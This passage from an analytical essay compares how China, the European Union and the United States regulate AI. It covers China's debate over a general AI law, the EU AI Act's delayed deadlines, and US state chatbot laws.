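Both groups want a general law. *人工智能法*, a symposium with contributions from Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024), appeared in a Beihang University journal. The editors wrote at the time that faster legislation had become the mainstream academic view, but that the law's aims, structure and specific rules were still in dispute.

One reason to act soon is that many agencies write the present rules, each for its own field, while AI risks cross those boundaries. Companies have complained about overlapping duties, too many steps before launch and the burden on smaller firms, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026). A general law could merge some of these duties and address questions that a departmental rule can't settle, such as copyright in training data.

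Although Zhi Zhenfeng works at the academy that leads the Model AI Law, he disagrees with its drafters, largely about when to pass a general law. In the *Legal Daily* interview, he argues that uses of AI differ so much that a law covering all of them may contain only empty principles. He prefers narrower rules now and a unified law later, once legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the existing rules work. He also wants to move filing, transparency and safety assessment into higher-ranking law when the time is right.

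Wang and colleagues also favour a phased approach. They would start with guidance from courts and agencies, let local governments run pilots, and pass small laws for urgent problems while work on the general law continues. Dai Xin, vice-dean of Peking University's law school, suggests a framework law that would name the values everyone in the industry must take seriously and settle which body decides what, but leave room for trial and error.

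Several of Zhong's interviewees mention the Collingridge dilemma, named after a British scholar of technology. A new technology is easy to regulate early, when nobody knows what harm it will do, and hard to regulate later, when the harm is clear but the technology is widely used. The dilemma is a reason not to wait for Zhi's conditions, since AI may never change slowly enough for legislators to feel that they understand it. It is an equally strong reason not to write detailed duties into a statute now. A framework law seems the best answer to both problems, and it could include the negative list, provided that companies get fair notice of changes to the list and can contest decisions based on it.

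### Where the official law stands

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature's Standing Committee. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, AI legislation was also in the legislature's plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has been published.

The plans of 11 May 2026 don't set a date either. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee placed the subject among its preparatory projects, which it will consider "as circumstances allow". Meanwhile, legislators have added AI to laws on other subjects. Jin's *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026) reports that the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article that supports AI research and calls for better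 ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. In August 2026 the Standing Committee reviewed a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Scholars have also kept drafting, and around the start of October 2026 Zhejiang University released its own proposal for an AI law. The team cut it from 174 articles to 99 over five rounds of revision, according to Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026).

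Official statements became more frequent in the second half of 2026. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said work on the AI law would speed up (TMTPost, *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, 2026). On 3 November another of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, together with rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI.

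Three days later the Standing Committee ended its session, having passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities, among others, and ratified an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) mentions no AI law among the measures adopted. The Interim Measures remain in force, more than three years after the seven agencies issued them.

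## China, the European Union and the United States compared

Tsinghua University lists EU law among Chen's research interests but lists no article by him devoted to comparing China with the EU and the United States, so the comparison must rely on other scholars and the laws.

In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025) compare legal tools, agencies, courts and local experiments. They liken the EU to a parent who tries to prevent harm, the United States to a night watchman, and China and Britain to partners of the companies they regulate. Grouping China with Britain is a reminder that countries with different political systems can use similar regulatory methods. However, the word "partner" understates the power of an authority that can suspend a company's service.

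### Horizontal and vertical regulation

Horizontal regulation means one law for AI in general, while vertical regulation means separate rules for particular uses or techniques. The AI Act is the usual example of a horizontal law. Kramer (2026), in *Tackling regulatory gaps in AI*, describes its four levels of risk. The Act bans practices such as social scoring, puts heavy duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment, requires transparency about chatbots and adds no rules for spam filters. China is the usual example of the vertical approach. When the Carnegie Endowment (2023) described it that way, China had one regulation for recommendation algorithms, including those that set prices and dispatch workers, and another for deep synthesis.

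The EU and China both mix horizontal and vertical rules, so the contrast between them is weaker than it looks. The Act's list of high-risk uses is a set of rules for eight particular areas. In June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), members also approved a ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. That ban is a narrow vertical rule because it targets a single type of app. China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information apply to AI in every industry, and the Interim Measures cover public generative AI services in almost any field.

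The remaining difference between the EU and China mostly concerns new products. In the EU, a new kind of AI system falls somewhere in the AI Act's scheme from its first day, even if the fit is poor. In China, it may face only the general laws until an agency writes a rule for it. *人工智能监管的路径选择*, a Chinese article on the AI Act, and Kramer both recommend that China combine the two approaches. The Model AI Law would do so with a general statute and a negative list of particular activities.

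### Who makes the rules and when they apply

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Particular techniques and services, plus data in general | AI systems by risk, general-purpose models by capability | Some states cover chatbots, powerful models or deepfakes |
| Rule-makers | Mostly ministries and agencies | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Mostly state legislatures, while federal agencies apply older laws |
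| Start of duties | Often weeks or months after publication | In stages from 2025 to 2028 | A date in each statute |
| Revision | The agencies amend or replace their rules | The Commission can change some lists, but most changes need new legislation | Legislatures amend statutes, and a president can cancel earlier orders |

The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Two more parts took effect on 2 August 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that companies must now tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that the Commission's AI Office can now enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

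The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on the same day, but the EU postponed them through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The Council gave final approval only about five weeks before the old deadline, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties for systems used in the eight listed areas now start on 2 December 2027. The last high-risk duties, for AI built into products that already need safety checks, start in August 2028.

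In the United States, most AI-specific duties come from state laws. Two important California laws took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information and report critical incidents, and SB 243 regulates companion chatbots. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk systems in 2024, then delayed it in 2025, before it took effect.

Federal regulators mainly use older powers, above all the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in the Federal Trade Commission Act. Congress has also passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

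The state laws have an uncertain future because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so companies have to comply in the meantime. Trump had also cancelled President Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office. Agile governance in Xue Lan's sense means revising a rule because regulators have learned something about it, and a quick reversal after a change of president isn't evidence that they have.

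### One chatbot in three markets

Suppose a company with its own language model launches a free chatbot for the general public in mid-December 2026, and some of its users are teenagers.

China demands the most before a chatbot launches. A general-purpose public chatbot is likely to count as a service that can influence public opinion, so the company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm. The company must also use lawful sources for its training data.

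In the EU the company doesn't need a permit, but it must prepare technical documentation for the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the Act presumes the model poses a "systemic risk", and the company must also notify the Commission and assess the dangers. The United States has no federal approval procedure for chatbots either. California's SB 53 requires a public report before release, but only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which leaves out most developers.

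After the launch, China requires the company to label AI-generated content, take steps to keep minors from becoming dependent on the service, and act against users who use it to break the law. In the EU the chatbot must make clear that it is an AI, unless that is obvious, and its output must carry a machine-readable mark.

The answer in California depends on what counts as a companion. Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, describes AI companions as chatbots built for personalised, emotionally intense interaction, and this chatbot wasn't built for that. But the test in SB 243 is whether a chatbot is capable of meeting a user's social needs, so a friendly general chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may well qualify. The company would then need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and at least every three hours it would have to remind users it knows are minors to take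 a break.

If the chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the company must correct the model and report to the authorities in China, where rules on protecting minors online ban content that induces self-harm. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents only for high-risk systems, from December 2027, and for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A smaller company with an ordinary chatbot may therefore have nothing to report under the Act, though the family could sue under national law. An EU directive that treats software as a product should make such suits easier, but it covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

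An American family would also go to court. Where SB 243 applies, it lets an injured person claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general might act as well, particularly if the company had advertised the chatbot as safe for children.

The differences would grow if another company put its own name on the chatbot and used it to screen job applicants. Mills notes that in the EU, a company that repurposes another's system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the company would have to assess and document the system as if it had built it. In China, the Interim Measures cover services to the public, so they would probably not apply to a chatbot used only by the company's own recruiters, although the country's law on personal information still would.

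### Whether China adapts faster

Zhang Linghan, who led the rival scholars' draft of a Chinese AI law, thinks China's method lets it keep pace with the technology. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) describes the method as a series of rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems, made when a use of AI starts to worry the public.

Emmie Hine, a technology ethics researcher, calls much the same history reactive. In CEPA's *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope*, written before the AI Act was final, she traces the rules on recommendation algorithms to public anger that algorithmic targets were pushing food-delivery workers to take risks in traffic. The deep synthesis rules followed a face-swapped video that spread widely in 2019, and the generative AI rules followed ChatGPT.

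The EU was reactive too, though Hine is right that the first people harmed get little from a rule that arrives afterwards. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lists that chapter among the later changes by Parliament and the Council, and Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, calls its insertion a "scramble". China's rules on generative AI took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT came out, two years before the EU's duties for the models behind such chatbots.

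China was slower with its deep synthesis rules, which took effect in January 2023, more than three years after the video that prompted them. Its speed may depend on how worried the authorities are, which would fit Hine's view that they care most about the Communist Party's control of information.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are a more recent test. On 8 May 2026, three Chinese agencies, including the internet regulator, issued guidelines on them. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), the agencies' guidelines set priorities in 19 areas of use, including healthcare and the courts. They are meant to promote agents as well as standardise their use, so their early release is stronger evidence of official attention than of protection for people harmed by a faulty agent.

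The charge of uneven enforcement is more serious. Hine reports that officials informally relaxed the licensing requirement for generative AI services and seemed to want only a security assessment. She also says that the campaign against technology companies in 2020 and 2021 relied on a 2008 competition law that had gone unenforced until then. Informal relaxation lets a regulator adapt without rewriting the rules, but it also makes possible the selective enforcement that Liu Quan warns about.

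### Companies and the public in Chinese rules

Hine's account puts the Party at the centre. Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu argue in *State, Society, and Market* that Chinese companies and the public also shape the rules. They dispute the common picture of a market-driven United States, a rights-driven EU and a state-driven China. Xuechen Chen teaches at Northeastern University London, and Lu Xu is the Lancaster specialist who remarked that officials can simply change a ministerial rule. Neither is a co-author of Chen Tianhao.

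They collected laws, standards, company policies and press reports, and sorted them by who acted, what norms they followed and what tools they used. Their first case is the protection of minors. China's controls on internet addiction began with online games in 2005 and later spread to video apps and generative AI. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have required providers to prevent addiction among all users, but the final text requires this only for minors. Tencent and Kuaishou helped draft a 2022 guideline on AI apps for children, and ByteDance limited users under 14 to 40 minutes a day on its video app Douyin. Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu think parents' demands explain these controls better than any fear for the regime's survival.

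Their second case is online content, including a category that studies of censorship often skip. Chinese rules restrict "undesirable" material, such as gore, vulgarity and misleading headlines, as well as illegal material. In February 2024, a popular video blogger falsely claimed to have found a Chinese pupil's homework in a Paris restaurant. The police penalised the blogger for spreading rumours, but the large platforms did far more damage by permanently closing the blogger's accounts, which earned 20 million yuan a year or more by press estimates. The authors think the platforms were protecting their business, since advertisers don't want to appear beside a fake.

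The study argues convincingly that the state isn't the only influence, but it is less successful at measuring how much influence the others have. The authors chose these two fields partly because private companies are visibly active in them, and they say politically sensitive fields need separate study. It is also hard to use documents to separate a platform's commercial motives from its wish to stay ahead of the regulator. The parents' case seems the stronger of the two, because a limit on screen time loses ByteDance viewers and has no obvious political use.

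If the authors are right, some of China's speed comes from outside the government. A platform can change its terms of service overnight, and those terms may be stricter than the law. The blogger, who had the most reason to complain, lost a livelihood under rules that no public body had written, and so had little chance of getting a court to review how they were made.

### Whether the EU's rules age too quickly

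The AI Act appeals to companies mainly because it offers legal certainty. It has one published text for the whole EU, a list of high-risk uses and public deadlines. The objection is that such a text becomes outdated.

Schrepel tested this by checking eight EU digital laws against 14 criteria for adaptability. He concluded that the laws provide for gathering information about their effects but include only weak means of acting on it. Under the AI Act, the Commission reviews the bans and the high-risk list every year, but parts of the governance system only every four years. National authorities and the Act's advisory bodies can recommend changes, but only the Commission can start them.

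Schrepel mistakenly writes that Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list but not remove them. The article's third paragraph allows removal if a use no longer poses a significant risk and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission can therefore relax the list as it learns, though it remains to be seen whether it will. Schrepel's wider point does hold for the definition of an AI system, which only a full amendment can change.

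The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a full amendment, within two years of publishing the Act, which is faster than Brussels is usually thought to move. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, finds the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline leaves those demands in place. Haynes, in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, gives the package somewhat more credit because it also simplifies duties for smaller organisations and adds restrictions on intimate deepfakes.

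The delay damaged the certainty that was supposed to make up for the Act's rigidity. A company that had prepared carefully for August 2026 had spent money early that it could have saved by gambling on a postponement. *欧盟《人工智能法》的实施压力与规则外溢* (2026) adds that the staged timetable creates uncertainty about compliance and that the Act overlaps with other EU laws. The article advises China to borrow particular tools, such as sandboxes and phased deadlines, for its own agile governance rather than copy the whole Act.

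Even so, the EU's uncertainty is easier for a company to manage than China's. The EU postponed its deadline through a public vote and a published regulation, which gave every system on the high-risk list the same extra 16 months. A provider in China that benefits from informal leniency has no such assurance.
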